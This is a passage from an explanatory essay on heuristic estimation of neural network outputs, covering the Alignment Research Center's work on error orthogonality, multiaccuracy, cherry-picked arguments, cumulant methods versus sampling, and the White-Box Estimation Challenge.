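(a + b)² − b² = a² + 2ab.

Writing E for the average over many cases, including a helps on average only if E[a²] + 2E[ab] is positive. We could also include only a fraction w of the correction. The mean squared error is then smallest when

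w = 1 + E[ab]/E[a²].

The next table shows how the results depend on E[ab], the average product of the two corrections, when E[a²] and E[b²] are both 1.

| E[ab] | Error without a | Error with all of a | Best weight on a | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
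| −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Including the whole correction is better than omitting it exactly when the best weight on it is above one half. If the omitted corrections tend to have the same sign as the included one, the best weight is above 1. For the variance of the sum in the neurons described above, the omitted correction b always cancels the included correction a, so the best weight is 0.

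The weight is a special case of a formula from Christiano and colleagues (2024) for the multiple of a predictor to add to an estimate to make it as accurate as possible. Although we know *a* exactly, it gets less than full weight because of what we have left out, whereas shrinkage gives a narrow class less than full weight because its data are noisy.

Narrower reference classes don't have this problem. If a is the difference between a subgroup's death rate and the whole hospital's, and b is the difference between a patient's outcome and the subgroup's rate, then E[ab] is zero. This is why the subgroup's rate is more accurate on average. The product of two corrections to a calculation need not average zero, so the proof doesn't extend to more detailed calculations.

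The formula is hard to apply because someone who has calculated only a doesn't know how a and b are related. They could calculate both for a sample of similar neurons and use the average, but deciding which neurons count as similar is a reference class problem.

### Impossible answers

A partly refined estimate can also have an impossible value. Christiano and colleagues (2022) describe an estimator for the probability that a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations such as AND and OR, outputs 1 when its input bits are random. The estimator tracks a given list of correlations and treats the rest as zero. It often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

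Three bits are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose x, y and z are each 1 half of the time, that x and y differ 5% of the time, and that y and z also differ 5% of the time. How often does y differ from both of the others? Since x and z differ exactly when y differs from just one of them,

P(x ≠ y) + P(y ≠ z) = P(x ≠ z) + 2 × P(y differs from both).

If we ignore the connection between x and z, we assume that they differ half of the time, which gives an answer of (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.5)/2, or −20%. But x and z differ at most 10% of the time, so the true answer is between 0% and 5%. Treating all three bits as unrelated gives 25%, which is a possible probability and is closer to the truth if the true answer is above 2.5%.

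A partly refined estimate of a variance can also go wrong. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1, X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If we ignore all the covariances, the variance of X − 2Y + Z is 6. If we include the two we know and treat the third as zero, it is −1.2. The second estimate is nearer the true value, which must lie between 0.04 and 0.8, but a variance can't be negative. We also can't use it in a calculation about a neural network when the next step needs its square root.

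We could replace every negative variance with 0. Christiano and colleagues (2022) object that this discards the information that went into the estimate and assumes that the terms we left out exactly cancel the ones we counted. They prefer to estimate the missing covariance from the known ones, as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the variance 0.42. This rule never produces a negative variance, and it is fast to compute when the known covariances link the variables in a chain or a tree. They don't know how to extend it to statistics involving more variables at once without an exponential increase in computation.

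Filling gaps in this way doesn't solve the problem of the three-input neuron. If we know only the correlation between inputs 1 and 2, the rule sets the others to 0, so the estimate is still 0.798. If we know both of the non-zero correlations, the rule gives inputs 2 and 3 a correlation of 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25, although the true value is 0. The estimated average output falls to 0.631, which is less accurate than the estimate that ignores every correlation.

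### Measurements on random networks

Wu and colleagues measured how added detail affects accuracy in networks with random weights. Their method tracks cumulants, which are statistics of the units' outputs, up to a chosen order K. Order 1 covers the means, order 2 the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the outputs depart from a bell curve. They tested K from 1 to 4 on networks with 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. For comparison, they estimated the true averages by running about 17 billion random inputs through each network.

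Squared errors here are in units of the variance of a single run, so sampling with N inputs has an error of 1/N. In networks of large width n, the error of the order-K estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so each extra order improves the estimate greatly. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse, especially when there are many layers. In some narrow, deep networks the error was above 10, more than ten times the error of running one random input.

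A likely reason is that the orders above K are small only in wide networks. The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n at width n, which is 1/16 at width 256 but 1/4 at width 16. In a narrow network, the omitted corrections can therefore be as large as the included ones, and they may not shift the estimate in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most

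c_K × (L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of hidden layers and c_K is a constant that depends only on K. They based this on a heuristic analysis, and in their tests at width 256 the error did grow roughly as Lᴷ in the deeper networks. If the conjecture is right, doubling the depth can multiply the error by 2ᴷ, which is 16 when K is 4, and doubling the width as well cancels the increase. Going from K to K + 1 multiplies the limit by (c_{K+1}/c_K) × (L/n). So another order of detail lowers the limit only if the width exceeds the depth by a large enough factor, and how large depends on constants that nobody has calculated in general.

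The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. At width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4, for the same amount of computation. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. This failure differs from the one in narrow networks because the estimate with K = 4 may still be more accurate than the one with K = 3, but using the extra computation for sampling would have improved accuracy more.

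The conjecture roughly accounts for these results. Wu and colleagues give a basic and a faster version of their method. The faster one takes about L²nᴷ steps, and running one random input takes about Ln², so we could run about Lnᴷ⁻² inputs in the same number of steps. Dividing the method's error by the error of sampling then gives about Lᴷ⁺¹/n². For K = 4 and n = 256, this ratio is 1/2,048 with 2 hidden layers, 1/64 with 4, and 1/2 with 8. The calculation ignores every constant, so the individual figures mean little, but it shows that each extra order increases the method's error relative to sampling by a factor of about L. Wu and colleagues believe that a method without sampling could avoid errors that grow with depth, but they haven't found one.

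### Leaving out the wrong thing

In another test, Wu and colleagues removed two small parts of their method that deal with how a unit varies on its own, and the error no longer shrank as the width increased.

The first part is called power cumulants. The method calculates the covariance between two units' outputs as a series in increasing powers of the covariance between their inputs. For two different units, the input covariance is small, so the first term is nearly enough. With a correlation of 1/16, the first term misses only about 2% of the total. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For a unit with an input variance of 1, the first term gives an output variance of 0.25, but the correct figure is 0.34. With power cumulants, the method calculates these variances separately and gets them right.

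Without power cumulants, every unit's estimated variance is about a quarter too low. The next layer sums contributions from all these units, so its estimated variance is too low by about the same proportion. Adding more units doesn't reduce the error, because they all have the same one.

The second part matters when K is odd. With K = 1, the method tracks each unit's mean and one extra number for the whole layer, the total of the units' variances. Without that number, the method has to assume that every unit's input has a variance of 1.

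An estimate can be far more detailed than another and still be less accurate because it omits one large correction. For example, at width 256, the full method with K = 1 tracks 257 numbers per layer, while the reduced method with K = 4 also tracks more than 180 million distinct fourth-order cumulants. In a wide enough network, the full method with K = 1 should still be more accurate, because its error keeps shrinking as width grows and the reduced method's error doesn't.

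### Arguments chosen to mislead

Somebody can also make the estimate less accurate on purpose, using only correct proofs. The true sum of the twenty digits is 78, and our estimate before any proofs is 90. Somebody who wants us to overestimate the sum can give us proofs for the nine digits that are 5 or more, which add up to 60. We still count each of the other eleven as 4.5, so our estimate rises to 109.5. Somebody who wants us to underestimate the sum can instead give us proofs for the other eleven digits, which add up to 18, and our estimate falls to 58.5.

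The possible error grows with the number of terms. Suppose we add 10,000 numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Their sum is usually within a few hundred of 0, but an opponent who reveals only the positive ones can push the estimate to about 5,000. Christiano and colleagues (2022) show that for some infinite sums the estimate never settles. The sum is finite, but its positive terms add up to infinity and its negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms we have seen, an opponent can therefore push the estimate as high or as low as they like by choosing what to reveal next.

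Christiano and colleagues (2022) show that two opponents, one arguing for a high value and one for a low value, don't cancel each other out when one side has stronger individual arguments. For example, suppose a sum has 3,000 terms equal to 2 and 6,000 equal to −1, so that it equals 0. We expect each unseen term to be 0 on average, since 2 is half as common as −1. The opponents take turns revealing one term each. Every round adds 2 and subtracts 1, so after 3,000 rounds the estimate is 3,000, although we have seen two thirds of the terms. With a similar infinite sum, the estimate grows without limit.

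A proof that the answer lies within certain bounds doesn't help either. Suppose we cap one of these infinite sums at 1 and −1, so the answer must lie between them. An opponent can reveal terms that add up to less than −100. The remaining terms are very unlikely to make up the difference, so we conclude that the answer is almost certainly −1. The opponent then reveals enough positive terms to bring the total above 100, and we conclude that the answer is almost certainly 1. They can repeat this forever.

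Christiano and colleagues (2022) conclude that we have to consider how somebody chose the arguments as well as what the arguments show. In the digits example, suppose we know that the speaker has revealed every digit of 5 or more. The remaining eleven digits must then be between 0 and 4, so we should count each as 2 instead of 4.5. The estimate becomes 60 + 22 = 82, which is closer to 78 than the original 90. But a heuristic estimator can't make this adjustment, because it receives only the arguments and makes no assumptions about where they came from.

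Christiano and colleagues (2024) leave open whether an estimator should detect cherry-picking itself or simply add up the arguments it receives. If it only adds them up, they want a measure of quality that gives one-sided arguments a low score. One candidate is surprise accounting, which co-author Jacob Hilton described in 2024. It penalizes an argument for each computation it contains, so a short argument that explains a fact scores better than a long list of calculations that happen to produce it. This doesn't stop a misleading argument from skewing the estimate, but it can help someone searching for good arguments to give the estimator.

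"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) is fairly optimistic about the problem. It notes that an estimate can still be a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and that estimates seem to fail to settle only for badly behaved quantities such as these infinite sums. If this also happened with ordinary quantities, the paper says, the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in question.

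A trained neural network raises a similar difficulty even if nobody intends to mislead. Training selects weights for their effect on the network's behaviour, so it may have created the correlations that a coarse estimate omits, and there is less reason to expect them to average out. Wu and colleagues proved their results only for random weights. They think an estimator for trained networks, or for networks designed to be hard to estimate, will probably need access to the training history or the process that selected the weights.

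## Iterated estimation and error orthogonality

A partly refined estimate is less accurate when the corrections it omits tend to cancel the ones it includes. Somebody who knew about this tendency would allow for it, and their remaining errors would no longer follow the pattern. Christiano and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into the principle of unpredictable errors, which requires that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

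They take the principle from Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a disease at 10% and is waiting for a test. There is a 20% chance of a positive result, which would raise her estimate to 30%, and an 80% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 5%. The average of the possible new estimates is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, the same as her current estimate. If the average were 15%, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate to 15%.

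The principle would add to three formal properties from the 2022 paper:

- **Constants.** For any written-out number c, G(c | Π) = c.
- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs.** We can turn a proof that Y is at least 0 into an argument such that G(Y | Π) is at least 0 whenever Π contains it.

Linearity and respect for proofs don't constrain an estimator enough. Eric Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis describes an algorithm that has both properties and estimates the average output of circuits. The algorithm lists the constraints they put on its estimates, then searches for numbers that meet them all. But its estimates can change when somebody adds an argument that contains no information.

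### Iterated estimation

Let Π′ be a set of arguments contained in a larger set Π. Iterated estimation requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner term, G(Y | Π), is the estimate we would get from all the arguments. It is the result of a calculation, so G can estimate it like any other quantity, and the outer G does this using only Π′. Under this property, our best guess of the estimate from Π is the estimate we already have from Π′.

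Take the sum of twenty digits again, and write π₁₀₁ for the proof about √101, π₁₀₂ for the proof about √102, and so on. Iterated estimation then has these consequences:

- With no arguments, the estimate of G(Y | π₁₀₁) should be 90, although its value is 90.5.
- Given π₁₀₁, the estimate of G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) should be 90.5, although its value is 90.
- With no arguments, the estimate of what all twenty proofs will give should be 90, although they give 78.

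Each proof replaces a 4.5 with a digit from 0 to 9, and the average of those digits is 4.5. Until we have worked through the proof, we have no reason to expect the estimate to rise or fall.

Christiano and colleagues (2024) want G to use only the arguments in the set it receives, because combining arguments is hard in general. So although G could read π₁₀₂ when we ask what it would return with π₁₀₂, they don't want it to.

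With linearity, the property also implies that G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π′) = 0, so the estimated error is always zero.

### Error orthogonality

Errors can average zero and still be predictable. Suppose a doctor's forecasts are 5 percentage points too high for smokers and 5 points too low for an equal number of non-smokers. Her average error is zero, but anyone who knows whether a patient smokes can predict which way she is wrong.

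Error orthogonality excludes patterns that G could find using its other estimates. For all quantities X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π, it requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of another quantity X, made from arguments we have already used for Y. If the error tended to be positive when the estimate of X was high and negative when it was low, their product would average more than zero, and we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X. The property is called orthogonality because statisticians call two quantities orthogonal when their product averages zero.

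Let X be the sixth digit of √101. Christiano and colleagues (2024) consider four choices of the sets. The last two violate the conditions and show why the property depends on them.

| Π, for estimating Y | Π₁, for estimating X | Π₂, for estimating the product | Estimated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | 0 |
| π₁₀₁ | π₁₀₁ | none | 0 |
| none | none | π₁₀₁ | 2.25 |
| none | π₁₀₁ | none | 8.25 |

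In the first row, the outer estimate uses the proof, so the estimate of X is 5 and the estimated error in Y is 0. In the second row, the outer estimate doesn't use the proof, but the estimate of Y already includes the digit, whatever it is, so knowing the digit wouldn't help predict the error.

In the third row, the outer estimate uses a proof that the estimate of Y did not. It puts Y at 90.5 instead of 90 and the estimate of X at 4.5, so the product is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. In the fourth row, the estimate of X uses a proof that the estimate of Y did not. A high digit would mean both a high estimate of X and a sum above 90, so the product averages 8.25, the variance of a random digit. An estimate's errors only have to be unpredictable from arguments that the estimate has already taken into account.

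Setting X = 1 in error orthogonality gives iterated estimation only under an extra assumption. Linearity covers multiplication by explicit numbers, but G(1 | Π₁) is a calculation whose result is 1. For the same reason, G(2 · 2 | Π) need not be 4, even though G(2 | Π) must be 2.

### Why the larger set of arguments should win

Error orthogonality would give us a version of the specificity principle for calculations. The derivation follows the one that favoured narrower reference classes. We split the error of the less detailed estimate into two parts:

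Y − G(Y | Π′) = [Y − G(Y | Π)] + [G(Y | Π) − G(Y | Π′)]

Call the first part A and the second part B. The square of the error is A² + B² + 2AB. Now let G estimate each term, using any set Π₂ contained in Π. The product AB equals A · G(Y | Π) − A · G(Y | Π′). Error orthogonality says that the estimate of each of these two terms is 0, since we can take X to be Y and Π₁ to be first Π and then Π′. That removes the cross term and leaves

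G((Y − G(Y | Π′))² | Π₂) = G((Y − G(Y | Π))² | Π₂) + G((G(Y | Π) − G(Y | Π′))² | Π₂).

The last term is the estimate of a square, so respect for proofs keeps it from being negative as long as Π₂ contains the argument that squares are never negative. Π₂ also needs a proof of the algebra, because G might otherwise give different estimates for two ways of writing the same quantity. So according to G, the larger set of arguments has an expected squared error no greater than the smaller set's.

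We can check this against the digits, where each unknown digit adds 8.25 to the expected squared error. The next two digits after those of √101 and √102 are 1 and 9.

| Proofs used | Estimate | Squared error G expects at the start | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 165 | 144 |
| √101 | 90.5 | 156.75 | 156.25 |
| √101 and √102 | 90 | 148.5 | 144 |
| √101 to √103 | 86.5 | 140.25 | 72.25 |
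| √101 to √104 | 91 | 132 | 169 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 | 0 |

The expected error falls with every proof, but the actual error fluctuates and is larger after four proofs than before the first.

The guarantee is therefore subjective. The theorem about hospital patients compared forecasts with the outcomes of real people. Here Y is a single fixed number, so the average covers only the values that G treats as possible, and G can be wrong about those. Suppose another estimator counts every unknown digit as 7 instead of 4.5. Its estimate starts at 140 and falls to 138 after the first proof and 135 after the second. If its expected value for each new digit is consistently 7, it can satisfy both properties for these digits. Yet 16 of the 20 proofs lower its estimate, and anyone who had looked at a few sixth digits could have predicted that most would.

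The neuron with three inputs raises a similar problem. An analyst who had studied many such neurons could predict the error from including only one of the two correlations. An estimator with no argument connecting the correlations can't, so it can use only one without violating the principle. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a summary of the 2024 paper, describes both properties as mainly "soundness" conditions. They make estimates consistent with one another but don't ensure that the estimator uses its arguments well.

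The derivation also requires Π′ to lie inside Π. If neither set contains the other, their union contains both, so G should expect an estimate from the union to be at least as accurate as one from either set. But the properties don't give a way to calculate the union's estimate.

### Two difficulties

Christiano and colleagues (2024) point out that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by special-casing. Whenever we ask it to estimate G(Y | Π) from a smaller set Π′, it could detect the form of the question and return G(Y | Π′). It could also return 0 for any product of the kind that appears in error orthogonality. Its estimates would then imply that larger sets of arguments have smaller errors, whether or not the arguments helped.

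They compare this with a program that checks proofs. Every statement of the form "if this program accepts p as a proof of x, then x is true" has a proof. If the program accepts p, then p proves x, and if it rejects p, a record of the rejection shows that the condition is false. A program that accepted all these statements without reading their proofs would make no mistakes, but we want it to accept them because it has checked the proofs. It is unclear whether an estimator could use this trick and still satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. If it couldn't, the new properties would be a real restriction.

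The other difficulty is that the properties barely constrain estimates for simple inputs. We can test linearity on the sum of two digits, but even the simplest case of iterated estimation requires an estimate of G's own output, so the expression contains the whole program for G. We can't write the expression down until we have chosen a program. The property therefore can't help us choose between an estimator that counts unknown digits as 4.5 and one that counts them as 7.

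### Accuracy over a distribution

To avoid both difficulties, Christiano and colleagues (2024) replace the outer G with an actual average. They choose a distribution D of expressions similar to the one we want to estimate. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over expressions Y drawn from D. The predictor is something we can calculate quickly for each expression. If X is always 1, the condition says that the errors average zero, and the estimator is 1-accurate. If X is the estimate itself, the estimator is self-accurate. An estimator is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is accurate with respect to each of them.

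The term "multiaccuracy" comes from research on algorithmic fairness. If X is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else, a forecast is X-accurate when its average for the patients with diabetes matches their death rate, which multicalibration also requires.

Their example uses expressions of the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. They discuss the estimator 3c₂, and the other three rows below are further examples.

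| Estimator | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | yes | yes | no | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 1 | no | yes | no | 10 |

The estimator 3c₂ is not c₁-accurate, because its error is 2c₁ and the average of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2. Adding 2c₁ makes it exact. Accuracy with respect to X requires only that the estimator contain the right amount of X, so the estimator 2c₁ is c₁-accurate even though its average squared error is more than twice that of 3c₂.

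We can state this exactly. Adding cX to an estimate f changes its mean squared error to

E[(Y − f)²] − 2c · E[(Y − f)X] + c² · E[X²].

The mean squared error of f + cX is smallest when c = E[(Y − f)X]/E[X²], which is 0 exactly when f is accurate with respect to X. So an estimator is X-accurate if and only if adding a multiple of X can't reduce its mean squared error. Similarly, adding a weighted sum of the predictors can't reduce the error of a multiaccurate estimator. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest mean squared error, so it gives a multiaccurate and self-accurate estimator.

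Shrinkage corrects a failure of self-accuracy. Small samples exaggerate how far a class differs from the broad average, so multiplying the observed difference by a number below 1, such as 0.32 for the rare complication, improves the estimate on average.

Accuracy is not transitive. Let Y be a standard normal variable, and consider the estimators f = Y + 1 and g = Y. The error of f is always −1, and −1 times g averages 0, so f is accurate with respect to g. The error of g is always 0, so g is accurate with respect to the constant 1. But f is not accurate with respect to 1, because its errors average −1. So when we refine an estimate in several steps, checking that each version is accurate with respect to the one before doesn't guarantee that the last is accurate with respect to the first.

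To apply the idea to a heuristic estimator, we treat each argument as a program that runs on the expression Y, such as "calculate c₁". Self-accuracy then requires that, whenever Π′ lies inside Π,

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(Y | Π′)] = 0.

Splitting the error as before now gives the objective result that adding arguments never increases the mean squared error over the distribution D. In the example, the error is 13 with no arguments, 9 after calculating c₁, and 0 after calculating c₂ as well.

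Wu and colleagues found that tracking higher-order cumulants often made their estimates less accurate in narrow networks, so the method can't be self-accurate over those networks. We could improve the more detailed estimate on average by multiplying it by a constant or adding a multiple of a less detailed one.

### Why accuracy was not enough

Christiano and colleagues (2024) nevertheless reject accuracy as a replacement for the two original properties, after testing it on two simple estimation problems. In the first, combining just two estimates by linear regression can be computationally infeasible. In the second, regression is easy but can give a negative estimate for a quantity that can't be negative, while a more natural way of combining the estimates isn't accurate.

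They consider the choice of D perhaps the greatest limitation, because it is "seemingly arbitrary". Choosing D is the same reference class problem as deciding which neurons count as similar to the one with three inputs. The theorem about larger sets of arguments holds only on average over whichever class we pick.

Christiano and colleagues (2024) want an estimate that depends only on the arguments, with no background distribution. They also mention a fourth candidate property, from Neyman's thesis. If Π′ lies inside Π, then G(G(X | Π′) · Y | Π) should equal G(X | Π′) · G(Y | Π), because Π already contains everything that determines G(X | Π′). This property also requires G to estimate its own output, so it probably has the same two difficulties. They still think that a good estimator should have some formal property of this kind, but they have not found a version they are satisfied with.

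### Later work

The Alignment Research Center has since moved away from looking for such properties. The *Research update* says that in 2024 the organisation mostly worked on modelling the statistics of a network's internal activity. The Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the more concrete goal of matching the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation.

The test for this goal also uses an average. The network receives a random context c along with its random input x, and the estimator has to predict the network's average output for each c. The estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, must be no larger than sampling's. Without the contexts, somebody could meet the target by writing the answer into the estimator's explanation. Unlike the accuracy test, this test needs no list of predictors, and the target has to hold for every network, so the average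 covers only the contexts.

The methods still use the idea of unpredictable errors. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post that gives one researcher's view, many of the estimates are sums of "subjectively" uncorrelated terms. The post's example is the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores +1 and every other number scores −1, and the quantity to estimate is the average score S.

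We presume that each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that the scores are unrelated, so our first estimate of S is 0. If we then calculate the scores of m numbers, we should divide their sum by 2³⁰, because they give no information about the rest. Sampling divides by m instead, which assumes that the other numbers are like the ones we checked. If we checked a million numbers and all of them scored +1, our estimate would be about 0.001, while sampling would give 1.

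The presumption makes the cross terms vanish, as error orthogonality did, so each score we calculate lowers the expected squared error by the same small amount. This guarantee is also subjective. Mathematicians have proved that the scores average close to 0 but not that they are unrelated, though this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about primes. The post accepts that the estimate could be terrible if the presumption were false, but argues that there would then be a heuristic argument explaining why, and that adding it would repair the estimate.

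That is a hope about which arguments exist, and the properties in the 2024 paper wouldn't establish it either. The post also defines subjective correlation only informally, through the odds that a smart gambler with limited computing power would set. Christiano and colleagues (2024) were looking for a formal version of the principle, and it is still missing.

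## Choosing the level of detail under a computing budget

If an estimator satisfies error orthogonality, an extra argument never makes its estimate less accurate in expectation. But working through an argument takes computation that we could use for something else, such as running the network on more random inputs, so it may be better to leave some arguments out.

### Running the network as the narrowest class

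Suppose we want to know what a network outputs for a particular input. We could estimate this from its average output over all inputs, or over inputs that resemble this one. The narrowest class contains only the input itself, and its "frequency" is the network's output. For the class containing only Flint the dachshund, we have to wait until he dies to get the statistics, but we can run the network at any time. So under strict specificity, we should run it.

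This is good advice for a single input. A network with 256 units per layer and 4 hidden layers has five 256 × 256 weight matrices, so one run takes 5 × 65,536 = 327,680 multiplications, which a laptop does almost instantly.

Sampling is a poor way to estimate how often a rare event happens. If the network does something dangerous on one input in a billion, we need about a billion runs to see it once, or 3.3 × 10¹⁴ multiplications at 330,000 per run. One sighting tells us little about the rate. If we expect k sightings, the count typically varies by about √k, so estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 100 sightings and 3.3 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. Checking every input is usually impossible, since even 100-bit inputs have about 10³⁰ possible values.

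Reichenbach's rule limits the level of detail to what the available records support. The doctor uses the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But the rule assumes the records are fixed, so it doesn't help her decide whether to pay for another survey, or help us decide whether to run the network another million times.

### When more calculation is worth its cost

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. In the earlier example, a doctor estimates a 10% chance of disease, and a test would either raise that estimate to 30% (a 20% chance) or lower it to 5%. Suppose the untreated disease does 100 units of harm, and treatment prevents it but always does 15 units of harm itself.

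Without the test, the doctor doesn't treat the patient, and the expected harm is 10 units. With the test, she treats after a positive result (15 units) and not after a negative one (5 units), so the expected harm is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units. The test is worth doing if it does less than 3 units of harm itself. If treatment did 35 units of harm, she wouldn't treat even after a positive result, so the test would be useless for her decision, although it would still make her forecast more accurate on average.

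Free evidence can't hurt in expectation because the doctor can always ignore it. Good applied similar reasoning to thinking. A chess player's probability of winning with a certain move changes as she calculates, although she learns nothing new about the position. Good called such probabilities dynamic. He recommended maximising expected benefit after allowing for the time and effort spent thinking, which he called type II rationality.

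Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a method for computer programs in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation is how much better we expect our chosen action to be after the computation than before it, minus the loss from the time it takes. A program should stop calculating when no available computation has a positive value. If we measure loss by the squared error of an estimate, we should keep refining the estimate as long as the expected reduction in error outweighs the loss from the extra time.

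For sampling, we can work out exactly when to stop. If one run has a variance of σ², the average of N runs has an expected squared error of σ²/N. If each unit of squared error costs v and each run costs c, the total cost is

vσ²/N + cN,

which is smallest when N = σ√(v/c). With σ = 1, v = £10,000 and c = 1p, we should stop after 1,000 runs, when the remaining error costs £10 and we have spent £10 on computing.

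The rule is harder to apply to heuristic arguments. Working out the value of a computation itself takes computation, so Russell and Wefald simplify by considering one step at a time and assuming the program will act straight after it. This can make a program stop too early, when two steps are worthwhile together but neither is alone. We also need to know, before doing a calculation, how much it is likely to change the estimate.

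### Probabilities for unfinished computations

Standard probability theory doesn't help here, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore give the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7 a probability of either 1 or 0, even though nobody can work out the digit in their head.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to assign probabilities to such claims. In an imaginary market, each mathematical statement has a ticket that pays £1 if the statement is true. The ticket's price is the statement's probability. Every day a program proves more statements, and the prices change. A trader is a strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited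 amount.

Suppose that on day n a market trades a ticket that pays £1 if the 2ⁿth digit of π is 7. The price is always 15p, but only 10% of these digits are 7s. A trader who keeps selling the tickets makes an average of 5p on each, so the profits grow without limit. To prevent this, the prices have to approach 10p, as long as no fast strategy can predict the digits better than the 10% frequency does.

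Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. It would be far too slow to use, and its guarantee covers only the long run, so the price on any given day can be badly wrong. It also doesn't accept heuristic arguments as inputs or choose which calculation to do next. Still, it gives a precise meaning, at least in the long run, to the odds that a smart gambler with limited computing power would set.

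### What accuracy costs in wide random networks

In wide networks with random weights, we can predict the benefit of more detail without a market, because Wu and colleagues proved how quickly their method's error falls. At width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The basic version of their method takes the same time, up to a constant factor. The faster version takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less, provided that ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Both results assume a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions (an activation function is the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), but the main experiments used units that replace negative values with 0.

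The theorems suggest how much detail to use. At width n, the squared error of the order-K estimate shrinks like 1/nᴷ, so we choose the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε², the largest squared error we will accept. If we want a squared error of at most one in a million at width 256, we choose K = 3, which gives about 1 in 17 million, because K = 2 gives only about 1 in 66,000. This ignores the constants and the effect of depth.

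Wu and colleagues also counted the arithmetic operations. The next table shows the main terms of their formulas, evaluated for a network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, using the faster version where there is one. One random run takes about 655,000 operations, counting additions and multiplications.

| K | Operations | Random runs for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | 2 |
| 2 | 480 million | 730 |
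| 3 | 11 billion | 16,000 |
| 4 | 2.1 trillion | 3.2 million |

The levels differ widely in how much computation they need, so a budget can fall between them. A budget of 10,000 runs is too small for K = 3, which leaves a choice between K = 2, which uses only 730 runs' worth of computation, and sampling with the whole budget. K = 2 is better only if its error is more than 14 times smaller than that of sampling with 730 runs. The best versions of the method did 10 to 100 times better than sampling at this depth, so either choice could be right. Wu and colleagues' "augmented" versions track part of the next order and fill some of these gaps.

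The method generally did a little worse relative to sampling when measured by running time instead of operation count, though it still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to inefficient code. They also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

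The method loses its advantage in deeper networks, and the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* announces prizes for better algorithms. The contest began with networks of 8 hidden layers and width 256. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next phase raised the depth to 32 layers and set a limit of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough for about 65,000 random runs.

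Contestants' reports suggest that sampling is hard to beat at this depth. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an entry that first tracked all the covariances, which did worse than ordinary sampling, and then switched to a sampler that scored 23 times better. The sampler uses two standard techniques, running inputs in pairs with opposite signs and adjusting each batch so that its statistics match those of the true input distribution.

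A computing budget can be split between kinds of evidence. In a later phase, which used networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, the entry in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combines a covariance-based estimate, weighted 0.75, with a sampling-based one, weighted 0.25. If the two errors are unrelated, the shrinkage formula gives these weights when sampling has three times the squared error, and the blend then has 25% less squared error than the covariance estimate alone. The entry reports a 24.85% reduction from its baseline on 100 public test networks.

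### Estimating rare events

Sampling is especially wasteful when the event is rare. If an event has probability p and we run the network N times, the typical error relative to p is about 1/√(Np). Once p is below 1/N, this error is more than 100%, so guessing that the event never happens would be more accurate.

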